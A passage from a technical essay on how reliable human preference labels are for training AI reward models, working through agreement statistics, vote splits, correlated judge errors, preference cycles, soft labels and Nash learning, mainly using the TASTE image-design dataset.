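With five raters and r = 0.152, this is 0.76/1.608, or about 0.47. Raising the correlation to 0.8, a common target for reliability, would take about 23 raters per panel. Zhu and colleagues don't report these figures, which follow from their average tau.

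The calculation assumes that both panels come from the same population of designers, judge the same images and work independently. It also treats 0.152 as exact, although that figure comes from only ten designers.

A correlation between margins doesn't show how often two panels would choose the same winner. That depends on how much the population's opinion varies from pair to pair. A beta distribution, a standard curve for quantities between 0 and 1, describes this variation well. With mean tau set to 0.152, it predicts 17.4% unanimous votes, 35.8% split 4–1 and 46.8% split 3–2. The real shares were 17.3%, 36.1% and 46.6%. The same curve gives these predictions for new designers:

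| First panel's vote | Chance that one new designer sides with its majority | Chance that a new panel of five has the same majority |
|---|---|---|
| 5–0 | 74% | 84% |
| 4–1 | 64% | 72% |
| 3–2 | 55% | 58% |
| All pairs | 61% | 67% |

Even a unanimous verdict has about a 1 in 6 chance of being reversed, and a 3–2 verdict is only slightly more reliable than a coin toss. The 61% for a new designer is well below the panels' majority probability of 74% because each designer on the original panel helped determine the majority.

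### Agreement in other preference data

Mean tau makes it possible to compare datasets that report agreement in different ways. The last two columns show the results of the Spearman–Brown formula for each dataset.

| Preference data | Mean tau or equivalent | Two raters agree | Correlation between two panels of five | Raters needed for 0.8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *TASTE*, colour harmony | 0.10 | 55% | 0.36 | 35 |
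| *TASTE*, all nine criteria | 0.15 | 58% | 0.47 | 23 |
| *TASTE*, prompt-specified typography | 0.22 | 61% | 0.59 | 14 |
| DesignPref, user interfaces | 0.25 | 62.5% | 0.63 | 12 |
| HPSv2, best four image generators | 0.30 | 65% | 0.68 | 10 |
| InstructGPT, text | 0.45 | 73% | 0.80 | 5 |

The figure in the DesignPref row is converted from the Krippendorff's alpha of 0.25 that Zhu and colleagues quote. The conversion assumes that each label is a choice between two designs and that chance agreement is one half. The alpha of about 0.19 for overall preference in *TASTE* isn't directly comparable, because it comes from ranks. The same preferences have a tau of about 0.16 on the scale in the table, so agreement in the two datasets probably differs by more than the two alphas do.

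These differences don't show that some groups of raters are more careful than others, because agreement also depends on how much the outputs differ in quality.

Some studies can't go in the table because their raters could declare ties. *Ideation Arena* (Chen, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) had 105 computer scientists compare pairs of research ideas written by AI systems, choosing either idea, a tie or "both bad". For overall quality, it reports 56.8% agreement and a Krippendorff's alpha of 0.61. With only two possible answers, 56.8% agreement would mean an alpha of about 0.14. Readers who saw only one of the reported figures could conclude that the experts barely agreed or that they agreed fairly well, depending on which figure they saw.

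The same study shows that a league table can be reliable even when single labels are not. Chen and colleagues recalculated their table 200 times, each time using half of the experts. The new tables had an average rank correlation of 0.98 with the full one, which is somewhat inflated because the full table includes the same half's votes. Tables from two separate halves would have a correlation of roughly 0.92. Each of the 24 systems appeared in about 500 comparisons, so errors in individual votes largely cancelled out. A reward model also learns from many labels at once, but it has to learn what makes one idea better than another, which is harder than estimating one average score per system.

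### Agreement without judging the particular output

Raters can agree for reasons that have little to do with the particular outputs they compare. For example, one image generator may usually be better than the others. Suppose designers prefer its images to each rival's 78% of the time, whatever the prompt, and order the other three generators at random. Mean tau would be about 0.15, as in *TASTE*. The votes would be 17% unanimous, 36% split 4–1 and 46% split 3–2, which also matches *TASTE* almost exactly.

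This doesn't show that the designers ignored the prompts, but mean tau and the vote splits can't rule it out. Win rates for each generator would help, but the main text doesn't give them. Consistent agreement that one generator is better is a real finding and useful for ranking generators, but it is less useful for a reward model that has to choose among several images from the same generator.

A shared position bias could have the same effect. If two people see the same arrangement and each choose the left-hand image 70% of the time, whatever it shows, the tau between them is 0.16. AI judges can have much stronger biases, and two that both favour the first image will often agree, whatever the images look like. Zhu and colleagues had six vision-language models, which take images and text as input, judge each pair twice with the images swapped. Depending on the model, 44% to 87% of verdicts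 favoured the same position both times rather than the same image.

Raters of written answers may share a liking for length or flattery. Prolific's *The State of HUMAINE* tested for both preferences in about 49,000 votes collected up to June 2026. Prolific recruits people for online studies. Each participant in this study talked to two anonymous AI models and chose the better one. A language model then scored the conversations for qualities such as flattery and helpfulness.

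Longer answers had no advantage, but more flattering ones won more often. A one-standard-deviation increase in a model's flattery advantage multiplied its odds of winning by 1.33, which would raise a 50% chance of winning to 57% for two otherwise equal models. Prolific attributes about 60% of this effect to differences between models. Its explanation is that some weak models happen to be flattering, but such models would lose more often, which should make flattery look less effective. When Prolific controlled for each model's overall strength, the multiplier fell to 1.12, which corresponds to a 53% chance. The multiplier for achieving the user's goal also fell, from 1.49 to 1.28.

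Each participant had their own conversations, so these votes don't measure agreement between raters. But they show that differences between models can make a feature of the models' answers seem more or less important than it is.

### Testing against a more realistic null

The random-rater null assumes that raters have no biases and no favourite generator, so rejecting it doesn't show that they agreed about particular images. A permutation test can use a more realistic null by shuffling the real data.

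For *TASTE*, a researcher could randomly shuffle each designer's 80 rankings of the generators on one criterion across the 80 prompts, separately for each designer. Every designer would still favour each generator as often as before, but the rankings would no longer match the prompts. The researcher would then recalculate mean tau and repeat the process thousands of times. The average of the shuffled results is the agreement due to general preferences among generators. If the real mean tau is clearly higher, the designers also agreed about particular images.

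Suppose two designers compare generators A and B on 80 prompts, and each picks A 64 times. Even if their choices had nothing to do with the prompts, they would both pick A on about 64% of prompts and both pick B on about 4%, so they would agree on about 54 of the 80. If they did agree on 54, a test against coin-tossing would give a p-value of about 0.001, but the result would not be unusual under the permutation test.

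The same method can control for other biases. A researcher could account for position bias by shuffling choices only among prompts where the same model's answer was on the left, and for a preference for long answers by shuffling only among prompts where the same model gave the longer answer.

Researchers also use permutation tests when a study's design makes the usual baseline wrong. In *A Multi-Stage Agentic Framework for Effective Counter-Narrative Generation and Refinement*, five students compared AI-written replies to three pro-Russian claims, with 130 replies per claim. Each student judged 170 pairs per claim, and no two students judged the same pair, so the researchers couldn't calculate tau from shared choices.

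The researchers first checked whether each student was consistent by ranking the replies from the student's choices and comparing the choices with that ranking. The average correlation was 0.75, but even random choices would have seemed fairly consistent, because each reply appeared in only two or three of a student's pairs and the ranking came from the same choices. The researchers therefore shuffled each student's choices 1,000 times while keeping the same pairs. The real choices were significantly more consistent than the shuffled ones in 34 of 45 cases and not clearly different from random in the other 11.

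To measure agreement between students, the researchers estimated a score for every reply from each student's choices and then calculated Kendall's W. W averaged 0.33, compared with the 0.20 expected from five random raters. This is equivalent to an average rank correlation of 0.16 between two students. The correlation may understate their real agreement, because scores based on two or three comparisons are very noisy.

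Their baseline for W came from shuffling each student's scores across all the replies, so it didn't control for general preferences. Each reply combined one of 13 rhetorical techniques with one of 10 writing styles. If all five students liked emotional writing and agreed on nothing else, W would still be above its baseline. Shuffling scores only among replies in the same style would show whether the students agreed on anything besides style.

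### When raters make the same mistakes

Shared mistakes also produce agreement. *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (Kohli, 2026) measured how often language models were wrong about the same items. Nine models from seven companies decided whether one sentence followed from another, contradicted it or did neither. A hundred people had already labelled each of the 1,000 items, and Kohli took their majority answer as correct.

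If the judges' mistakes had been independent, a majority vote of the nine should have been right about 94% of the time. The actual majority was right 72.0% of the time, hardly better than the best single judge at 71.8%. All nine judges were wrong on 51 items, but independent mistakes would have produced fewer than one such item. When the judges reached a unanimous verdict, as they did on 319 items, they were wrong 9% of the time.

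Kohli summarised the problem as an effective number of votes. For k judges whose errors have an average correlation of c, this is

k / (1 + (k − 1)c)

The average correlation was 0.391, so the nine judges were equivalent to 9/4.13, or about 2.2, independent votes. Adding similar judges could not raise this above 1/0.391, or about 2.6. Changing the instructions had little effect, and asking the judges to reason step by step slightly increased the correlation. On RewardBench, where judges choose the better of two answers, the nine were equivalent to 2.0 independent votes.

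Some items are hard for everyone, which would make errors overlap even if the judges worked independently. To allow for this, Kohli ran a permutation test that divided the items into three bands by how much the human labellers had disagreed, then shuffled each judge's errors within each band. This kept each judge's error rate in each band the same but broke any other link between the judges. The average correlation in the shuffled data was 0.06, so the three bands explain little of the overlap. Items within a band can still differ in difficulty, so the test may not remove the whole effect of difficulty.

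People's errors seem to overlap less. Kohli estimated that ten human labels were worth between 4.0 and 5.8 independent votes, depending on the dataset. The estimate treats labellers as interchangeable, because the data don't identify who gave each label.

In Spearman–Brown, a higher correlation makes a panel more reliable, because a second panel would give similar results. Kohli's formula for effective votes has the same denominator, but it uses the correlation between errors, so a higher correlation makes the panel less informative. Spearman–Brown predicts that if a second panel of nine similar models judged the same items, the two panels' numbers of errors per item would have a correlation of 0.85, so the panels would tend to make mistakes on the same items.

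Researchers can tell correct agreement from shared error only when they have an independent standard of correctness. They can check the spelling on a poster against the prompt, but colour harmony has no such standard, so nobody can tell how much of the designers' agreement is error.

### Would the same rater give the same answer again?

Agreement between raters may be low because their tastes differ or because each rater's answers change from one occasion to the next. Researchers can distinguish these causes with a test–retest study, in which raters repeat some of their earlier judgements.

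The *TASTE* designers judged each pair only once, so how often they would repeat a choice is unknown. The answer would greatly change the meaning of a mean tau of 0.152. If designers would repeat 75% of their choices, the correlation between their first and second answers would be 0.5. Dividing 0.152 by 0.5 gives 0.30, the estimated correlation between two designers' steady preferences, with the changeable part removed. Other repeat rates give very different results:

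| Choices a designer would repeat | Correlation between first and second answers | Correlation between two designers' steady preferences |
|---|---|---|
| 60% | 0.2 | 0.76 |
| 75% | 0.5 | 0.30 |
| 95% | 0.9 | 0.17 |

The designers in the first row have similar tastes but answer very erratically, while those in the last row each have consistent preferences but share little in taste. Repeating even a small share of the pairs would help distinguish these cases.

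Few AI preference datasets include repeated judgements. As the closest substitute, Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, looked at cases where the same person had rated two very similar items. They used PRISM, a collection of ratings of chatbot answers, and PluriHarms, in which people rated how harmful various prompts were. Both use 100-point scales. The researchers counted a difference of at least 15 points as inconsistent, and found this in 20% of the similar pairs in PRISM and 36% in PluriHarms.

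The 36% overstates instability. It is based on seven pairs of prompts, and the researchers judged that in four of them one prompt was more harmful than the other, so people had good reason to rate them differently. On the three pairs that meant the same thing, 29% of ratings differed by more than 15 points and 17% by more than 30. One person gave 100 to one request for help in overriding a nuclear reactor's safety controls and 0 to another with the same meaning.

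PRISM also contains some exact repeats. One person rated the same exchange of greetings 10, 50 and 100 on different occasions. The researchers analysed 44 identical repeats, which they had selected because the ratings differed by at least 15 points. These cases therefore show that large changes happen, but not how often.

Ghafouri and colleagues also tested whether inconsistent raters affect the final labels. In PluriHarms, the more consistent half of the raters gave harm ratings 13 points higher on average than the other half. Removing highly inconsistent raters changed the majority verdict for 18.6% of prompts on whether the prompt was harmful.

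This shows the choice of raters matters, but the filtered labels may not be better. A rater who gives every prompt 100 is perfectly consistent and gives the highest possible harm ratings. Filtering by consistency could therefore favour people who use the top of the scale, whether or not they read carefully. The researchers say the effect of such filtering on reward models is still unknown.

Prolific also had no retest data when it published its report. Its best models correctly predicted only 66% of participants' choices, and it planned to have people repeat the same comparisons to find out whether its models' errors came from noise or from preferences they missed. Prolific suggests that the 66% limit is connected to its finding that a single overall impression explains 65% of the variation in participants' ratings. But guessing would give 50% accuracy and explain none of the variation, so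 the two numbers are on different scales and their closeness may be a coincidence.

### Consistent answers to the wrong question

A label is valid if it measures what the researcher intended. Raters can agree with each other, and with their own earlier answers, without giving valid labels. For example, the rater described earlier who always picked the brighter image would give consistent but invalid labels if the question was about typography.

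Raters may also interpret the same question differently. Ghafouri and colleagues give the example of "helpful", which one person may take to mean informative, another emotionally supportive and a third practical. Each could give the same answers a month later, so a retest wouldn't reveal the problem. Researchers could interview raters about how they understood the question, or compare how different groups answer several related questions. The solution is to write a clearer question, because adding raters would only average answers to different questions.

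People also don't always judge separate qualities separately. In Prolific's study, participants rated the models' task performance, communication style, smoothness of interaction and trustworthiness, and chose an overall winner. One overall impression accounted for most of the variation in all five answers, so a person who prefers a model may rate it higher on everything.

### Disagreement may be a real difference in taste

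All these calculations treat disagreement as a problem, but two designers can disagree without either being wrong. The *Human Creativity Benchmark* makes this argument about creative professionals, and Ghafouri and colleagues accept that some disagreement reflects real differences in values. They recommend keeping such differences in the data, and removing or giving less weight to answers from people with no real opinion.

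Prolific found some evidence that people have lasting differences in how they judge. It sorted votes by whether a participant's ratings of four qualities supported their overall choice. In about 42% of votes, nearly all the ratings supported the choice. In 41%, only some did and the others were tied, and in 17%, at least one rating favoured the losing model. When Prolific sorted votes into more detailed patterns, 9,681 people who made more than one comparison repeated their own pattern 2.7 times as often as expected by chance. Age, country, education and ethnicity explained only about 1% of the differences in how people judged.

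Those patterns describe how people reach a decision, and knowing a person's pattern didn't help Prolific predict which answer they would choose, so the patterns are weak evidence of lasting differences in taste. The retest that would detect careless answers would provide better evidence. A designer who keeps choosing the same poster while colleagues keep choosing the other probably has different taste, and removing that designer would raise agreement by discarding a real opinion.

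Adding raters can't settle a disagreement between stable preferences. If 60% of designers consistently prefer poster A and 40% consistently prefer poster B, a panel of 1,000 will almost always choose A. The majority label is then highly reliable but still wrong for 40% of designers.

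## What do agreement and cycles imply for training and scoring models?

Weak agreement among raters limits how accurately any model can predict their majority preferences. Cycles also limit a reward model that gives each output one score, because it can't reproduce them. In *TASTE*, weak agreement matters far more than cycles.

### How well models predicted the designers' verdicts

Zhu and colleagues tested nine existing systems on 4,320 pairs of images, checking how often each picked the image that most of the five designers preferred. Six were vision-language models and three were scorers, which rate one image at a time. The systems were right between 49.9% and 54.3% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. The best was HPSv2.1, a scorer trained on more than 640,000 human comparisons of AI images.

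The researchers then trained small models on the designers' choices. An existing vision-language model converted the prompt and images into lists of numbers, and a small network called a head used them to predict a preference. The best head matched the majority's choice on 61.1% of validation pairs. Zhu and colleagues compare this with a "single-rater" ceiling of 74.1% and conclude that the head is about 13 points below a typical designer.

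### The ceiling counts each designer's own vote

The 74.1% is the average majority probability. Zhu and colleagues describe it as one rater's accuracy against the majority of the other four, but their formula divides the majority's votes by all five. Each designer's own vote therefore counts toward the verdict used to judge them. In a 3–2 vote, for example, three designers are automatically counted as right.

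The same formula would give a ceiling of about 69% for a panel that voted by coin toss, even though nobody could predict those votes more than half the time.

A fair test compares each designer with the other four and counts a tie as half right. If the vote is 5–0, every designer matches the others. If it is 4–1, the four in the majority each see the others split 3–1 in their favour, and the dissenter is wrong, which gives 80%. If it is 3–2, the three in the majority each see the others tied 2–2 and score one half, while the two in the minority score zero. The average is 3 × 0.5/5, or 30%. With the paper's split shares, the overall rate is

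0.173 × 1 + 0.361 × 0.8 + 0.466 × 0.3 ≈ 0.60

The same calculation gives exactly 50% for random raters, as it should. The 60% doesn't appear in the paper, but it follows from the paper's figures. It means the head performs as well as a single designer.

The table adds two more comparisons, both calculated from the beta curve fitted earlier to the *TASTE* votes. A new designer is one who wasn't on the panel. The best possible predictor always picks the image that most designers in the population prefer.

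| Vote split | Paper's ceiling | One designer against the other four | New designer | Best possible predictor | Trained head |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5–0 | 100% | 100% | 74% | 95% | 65.3% |
| 4–1 | 80% | 80% | 64% | 83% | 60.0% |
| 3–2 | 60% | 30% | 55% | 63% | 60.2% |
| All pairs | 74.1% | 60% | 61% | 76% | 61.1% |

The new designer is the closest comparison for the head, because neither voted on the panel and both try to match all five designers. The two are almost equal overall, but the head does worse on unanimous pairs and better on 3–2 pairs. A model that had learned the designers' shared preferences should find unanimous pairs much easier. Zhu and colleagues also found this pattern surprising, and it may be partly noise.

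The corrected figure has several weaknesses. Leaving out ties instead of counting them as half would raise it from 60% to 64%. The split shares cover all nine criteria, but the paper refers in one place to seven when describing the head's results. The 61.1% is also the best result from several designs compared on the same validation data, and choosing the best this way tends to overstate its score. If the researchers held back a tenth of the pairs, the standard error of that result would be at least 2.3 points. The head therefore performs at roughly the level of one designer, and it isn't possible to tell from the data which is better.

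A model that matches one designer can still improve, since the best possible predictor would be right about 76% of the time. The paper's second ceiling, 76.7%, is close to this only by coincidence. It assumes that a model predicts every 5–0 and 4–1 vote correctly and guesses on the rest, which would again give 69% if the panel voted by coin toss.

The correction also changes how existing systems compare with designers. On mood and tone, HPSv2.1 matched the majority 59.0% of the time, and one designer compared with the other four would match it about 59% of the time. On colour harmony, the figures are 57.1% and 56%. The gaps are clearest on criteria that can be checked against the prompt. One designer would score about 65% on prompt-specified typography and 61% on spatial accuracy, while the best existing systems scored 57.1% and 54.4%. With 480 pairs per criterion, each system's score has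 a standard error of at least 2.3 points, and choosing the best of nine systems slightly favours the systems in these comparisons.

Position bias explains part of the vision-language models' low scores. If swapping the two images changed a model's verdict, the researchers scored that pair as half right. On pairs where the verdict stayed the same, the models matched the designers 55% to 66% of the time, although those pairs may have been easier.

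### Why one score per output can't represent a cycle

Under the Bradley–Terry model, if a share p of people prefer A to B, the scores have to satisfy

r(A) − r(B) = log(p/(1 − p))

The right-hand side is called the log-odds. In the earlier three-designer cycle, every majority was two-thirds, so each preference has log-odds of log 2, or about 0.69. The three log-odds add up to 2.08, but the score differences around the loop always add up to zero, because each score is added once and subtracted once. *The Representation-Rationalizability Tradeoff in Reward Learning* (Dong, Yu and Poupart, 2026) uses this example to show that no set of scores can fit all three preferences.

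The best compromise is to give all three posters the same score, which predicts 50% on every pair. Developers usually measure the fit by log loss, the average of −log(q), where q is the probability the model gave to the choice a person actually made. Equal scores give a log loss of 0.693, and a model that predicted the true two-thirds shares would have 0.637, so the cycle raises the loss by 0.057. If the three majorities were only 55%, the increase would be about 0.005, so a cycle of narrow majorities does little harm. Direct preference optimization has the same limitation, because it trains the language model as if every response had a score.

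### Cycles become near certain in long lists

Liu, Long and colleagues (2025), in *Statistical Impossibility and Possibility of Aligning LLMs with Human Preferences*, require only that the majority's choice in each pair get the higher score, without assuming the Bradley–Terry formula. They prove that, if no pair is tied, such scores exist exactly when the majority preferences contain no Condorcet cycle. Without a cycle, the preferences put the outputs in a single order, and each output's position in that order can serve as its score.

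They then prove that cycles become almost certain as the number of responses grows. For at least three labelers who rank n responses at random, the chance of a cycle is at least

1 − c₁e^(−c₂n)

where c₁ and c₂ are positive constants. The result also holds for some labelers who don't rank at random. In the Luce model, each response has a weight. A labeler chooses a favourite with probability proportional to the weights, then chooses the next from those left, and so on. As long as all the weights stay within a fixed range, cycles still become almost certain. Liu and colleagues conclude that reward models will fail to represent human preferences.

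That conclusion is too strong, because these cycles come from having few labelers. In the Luce model, a random labeler ranks A above B with probability w(A)/(w(A) + w(B)), where w is a response's weight. If each response's score is the logarithm of its weight, this is the Bradley–Terry formula. For example, weights of 2 and 1 give A a two-thirds chance of ranking above B, and so does a score difference of log 2. A reward model could therefore represent the whole population's preferences perfectly, even though a small panel drawn from that population would almost certainly produce a cycle in a long list. For a fixed list of responses with different weights, adding labelers makes the cycles disappear. Dong and colleagues wrongly describe the theorem as showing that cycles become nearly certain as the pool of annotators grows.

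Long lists can still contain cycles when the cycle rate is below chance. Each cyclic prompt in *TASTE* has one or two cyclic triples, so between 2.9% and 5.8% of all triples are cyclic, compared with 6.9% for random rankings. A list of ten similar outputs has 120 triples, so at those rates it would contain between 3.5 and 7 cyclic ones on average. Counting how many majority preferences a set of scores would get wrong is therefore more useful than checking whether any cycle exists.

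With four outputs, a single score per output has to contradict at most one of the six majority preferences, since reversing one preference is enough to remove any cycle. In *TASTE*, 84 prompts have cycles, so one score per image could in principle reproduce all but 84 of the 4,320 majority preferences, or 98.1%. The share could be lower for longer lists, but with four outputs, cycles are a minor obstacle compared with the trained head's 39% error rate.

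Zhu and colleagues found that heads that scored each image separately stayed at about 58.3% accuracy across all the settings they tried, while a head that took both images together as input reached 61.1%. Separate scores could express nearly all of the majority preferences, which casts doubt on their explanation that the difference comes from comparisons such scores can't express. The joint head may have learned more from limited data, or the difference may be due to chance. When the joint head was also given the name of the criterion, its accuracy fell to 58.6%.

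Dong and colleagues raise a different concern, about the numbers a reward model uses to describe each response. A coarse description treats some responses as identical, which loses information but can hide cycles that a more detailed description would expose. In their tests on preferences for sushi, jokes and chatbot answers, the total error was often lowest at a medium level of detail. If the detailed description keeps every distinction in the coarse one, a perfectly fitted model could ignore the rest and do no worse, so the extra error at higher levels of detail must come from imperfect fitting or from restrictions on the scores.

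### Soft labels and majority labels

A soft label records the share of votes, such as 0.6 for a 3–2 split, whereas a majority label records only the winner. In a Bradley–Terry model, a soft label of 0.6 corresponds to a score difference of 0.41, and 0.8 corresponds to a difference of 1.39. Majority labels make every vote look unanimous, which pushes the scores as far apart as the training allows.

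The choice between soft and majority labels can change which output gets the highest score. Suppose five designers rank posters A, B and C. Two rank them ABC and three rank them CAB. A beats B by 5–0, and C beats both A and B by 3–2, so C is the overall winner and there is no cycle. According to Halpern and colleagues, a Bradley–Terry model with a free score for each output ranks outputs by their average share of the votes when every pair appears equally often in the data. A has 7 of the 10 votes in its two contests and C has 6, so soft labels put A first. Majority labels rank outputs by the number of contests they win, which puts C first. Liu and colleagues use this example to show that reward training can miss the overall winner. The developer has to decide whether A's unanimous win over B outweighs its narrow loss to C, so neither result is simply a mistake.

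Raw vote shares still exaggerate the evidence from a small panel. A 5–0 vote gives a soft label of 100%, but a new designer would agree with it only about 74% of the time. Developers can correct for this by adding the same number of imaginary votes to each side before calculating the share. Under the beta curve, that number is (1/T − 1)/2, where T is mean tau. For *TASTE* as a whole, it is about 2.8, which gives labels of 55%, 64% and 74% for 3–2, 4–1 and 5–0 votes. The number is higher where agreement is weaker, at about 4.4 for colour harmony compared with 1.7 for prompt-specified typography.

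Zhu and colleagues recommend soft labels that give more weight to pairs with more agreement. In their own tests, switching between majority and soft labels made no clear difference to accuracy. But accuracy is a poor test of soft labels, because two models can pick the same winners and differ in how well they predict the size of the majority. Log loss on votes the model hasn't seen would measure that difference.

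The researchers also trained on each designer's vote separately. This adds no information unless the model's input identifies who cast each vote, because the log loss of five separate votes equals that of one soft label counted five times. The researchers, however, say it gives about five times as much independent signal per pair.

### Separate models for criteria and raters

*TASTE* trained a separate head for each criterion. This lets a developer give more weight to lettering for a poster and to colour for an illustration, without relying on how the designers combined the criteria in an overall verdict. But each head has only 480 pairs to learn from. Separate heads also don't solve the problem of cycles, because a weighted sum of scores is still one score per image.

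A set of reward models, one for each rater, can represent a cycle. In the three-designer example, each designer has a consistent ranking, so a separate model can fit each designer perfectly. Together, the three models reproduce the two-thirds majorities exactly. Halpern and colleagues describe how a developer can use such a set by matching each user to the closest model, showing the user several answers, or picking a model at random each time.

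Fitting these models requires rater identities and many choices from each person. Each designer on the Aesthetics panel made 2,400 choices, but few datasets have that many per rater. Researchers usually pool data across raters, either by grouping similar raters or by describing each person's taste as a mixture of a few common patterns. Halpern and colleagues report that the second approach can estimate a new user's mixture from a handful of preferences. They also warn that personalization can narrow the information people see and reinforce their existing views.

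### Nash learning from human feedback

Nash learning from human feedback, introduced by researchers at Google DeepMind, replaces the reward model with a preference model. The preference model compares two responses and predicts what share of people would prefer the first, so it can represent a cycle. The developer then treats training as a game between two language models, where the goal of each is to give the response that people would prefer to the other's. Training aims for a Nash equilibrium, where neither model can do better by changing only its own strategy.

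In the three-designer cycle, a model that always shows poster A loses to one that always shows C two-thirds of the time. B loses to A, and C loses to B, at the same rate. The equilibrium is to show each poster a third of the time, which wins half the time against any opponent.

The result is less obvious when the majorities differ. Suppose one designer ranks the posters ABC, two rank them BCA and two rank them CAB. A beats B by 3–2, B beats C by 3–2, and C beats A by 4–1. The table shows how often each strategy would win:

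| Strategy | Against A | Against B | Against C | Worst case |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always A | 50% | 60% | 20% | 20% |
| Always B | 40% | 50% | 60% | 40% |
| Always C | 80% | 40% | 50% | 40% |
| A 20%, B 60%, C 20% | 50% | 50% | 50% | 50% |

The last row is the equilibrium. A Bradley–Terry model would score C highest because C has the largest share of the votes, but Nash learning shows C only a fifth of the time. It favours B because B beats C, which would otherwise be the strongest choice.

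Liu and colleagues prove that, if there are no ties, the Nash learning equilibrium uses more than one response exactly when there is no overall winner. The method therefore preserves minority preferences, which they present as a benefit, only when there is no overall winner. If A and B are the only options and 60% of designers prefer A, Nash learning always shows A and the other 40% never get their choice. It also shows only the overall winner when the responses below it form a cycle. The share of prompts without an overall winner is therefore more relevant to this method than the cycle rate. Zhu and colleagues don't report that share, but it can't exceed the 11.7% of prompts with a cycle.

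Random answers may also be unwelcome where people expect consistency. *Stackelberg Learning from Human Feedback* (Pásztor, Kleine Buening and Krause, 2025) proposes a game in which one model answers first and the other sees that answer before replying. In the three-designer cycle, the second model can always reply with the poster that beats the first model's. Repeating this step shows the user each poster in turn, without random choices.

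Halpern and colleagues give another argument for Nash learning, based on people's average satisfaction with the model's responses. Nash learning's worst-case loss of satisfaction is nearly the smallest possible for any method that uses only anonymous pairwise choices. This guarantee assumes that each person chooses according to a Bradley–Terry model, and it doesn't show which method works better on typical data.

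### The case for keeping scalar rewards

A scalar reward gives each output one score, so picking the best of 100 images takes 100 scores, whereas comparing every pair takes 4,950 judgements. If most of the cycles on small panels are sampling noise, a scalar model, which can't represent cycles, may also predict new raters' judgements better. Calculating a Nash equilibrium from five votes would then mean treating noise as real disagreement.

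The measured benefit of letting a reward model represent cycles is also small so far. In *Transitivity Meets Cyclicity*, Huang, Li and colleagues (2026) combined an ordinary score with a second component that can represent cycles. On RewardBench 2, the combined model outperformed a Bradley–Terry model and an earlier cyclic model, with a gain of 1.23% in the example they highlight. They report larger gains when they used it to train language models, but they also changed the training method. Better benchmark results don't show that the model learned real cycles, since the second component also makes it more flexible.

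Scalar rewards have a weakness when there is a cycle, because the option that scores highest can depend on which pairs the developer collected. Pásztor and colleagues show this with the three-designer example. If the data leave out C against A, A scores highest. If they leave out A against B, B does, and if they leave out B against C, C does. Collecting every pair, as *TASTE* did, avoids this problem.

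Near-duplicates can have a similar effect, as Halpern and colleagues point out. Suppose the developer adds a copy of B to the cycle. A beats both versions, so its average share of the votes rises from 50% to 56%, while C's falls to 44%. A now has the highest score, although nobody's opinion has changed. Developers can reduce the problem by giving near-duplicates less weight, but they have to decide which responses count as near-duplicates.

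### Which decisions the three tests can inform

Mean tau, majority probability and the cycle rate describe the labels. They can suggest which training methods are worth trying, but choosing between those methods requires held-out data that the developer uses only for the final comparison.

| Decision | What the tests can show | What held-out data must show |
|---|---|---|
| Train on the labels at all | Whether raters agree more than chance | Whether a model can predict votes on new prompts |
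| Use soft labels | How many imaginary votes to add | Whether soft labels lower the log loss on new votes |
| Train one model per criterion | Which criteria have the most agreement | Whether separate models predict better than a shared one |
| Train rater-specific models | Which pairs of raters agree most, if the analyst calculates tau for each pair | Whether a rater's own model predicts that person's new choices better than a shared one |
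| Replace scalar rewards | How many majority preferences scores can't fit | Whether new raters prefer the resulting outputs |

The choice of held-out data determines what the test can show. All six pairs from a prompt should go in the same split, because a model trained on A beating B and B beating C can often predict that A beats C. Testing whether the model predicts the tastes of designers in general requires designers whose rankings were not used in training. A developer who wants to score images from a new generator should leave one generator out of training.

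The comparison should also include a rule that ignores the images and always picks the more popular generator. In the earlier example, where designers preferred one generator to each rival 78% of the time and ordered the others at random, this rule would match the panel's majority on about 71% of pairs. Zhu and colleagues don't report this rule's score, so it isn't clear how much of the head's 61.1% comes from judging the designs and how much from recognizing which generator made them.
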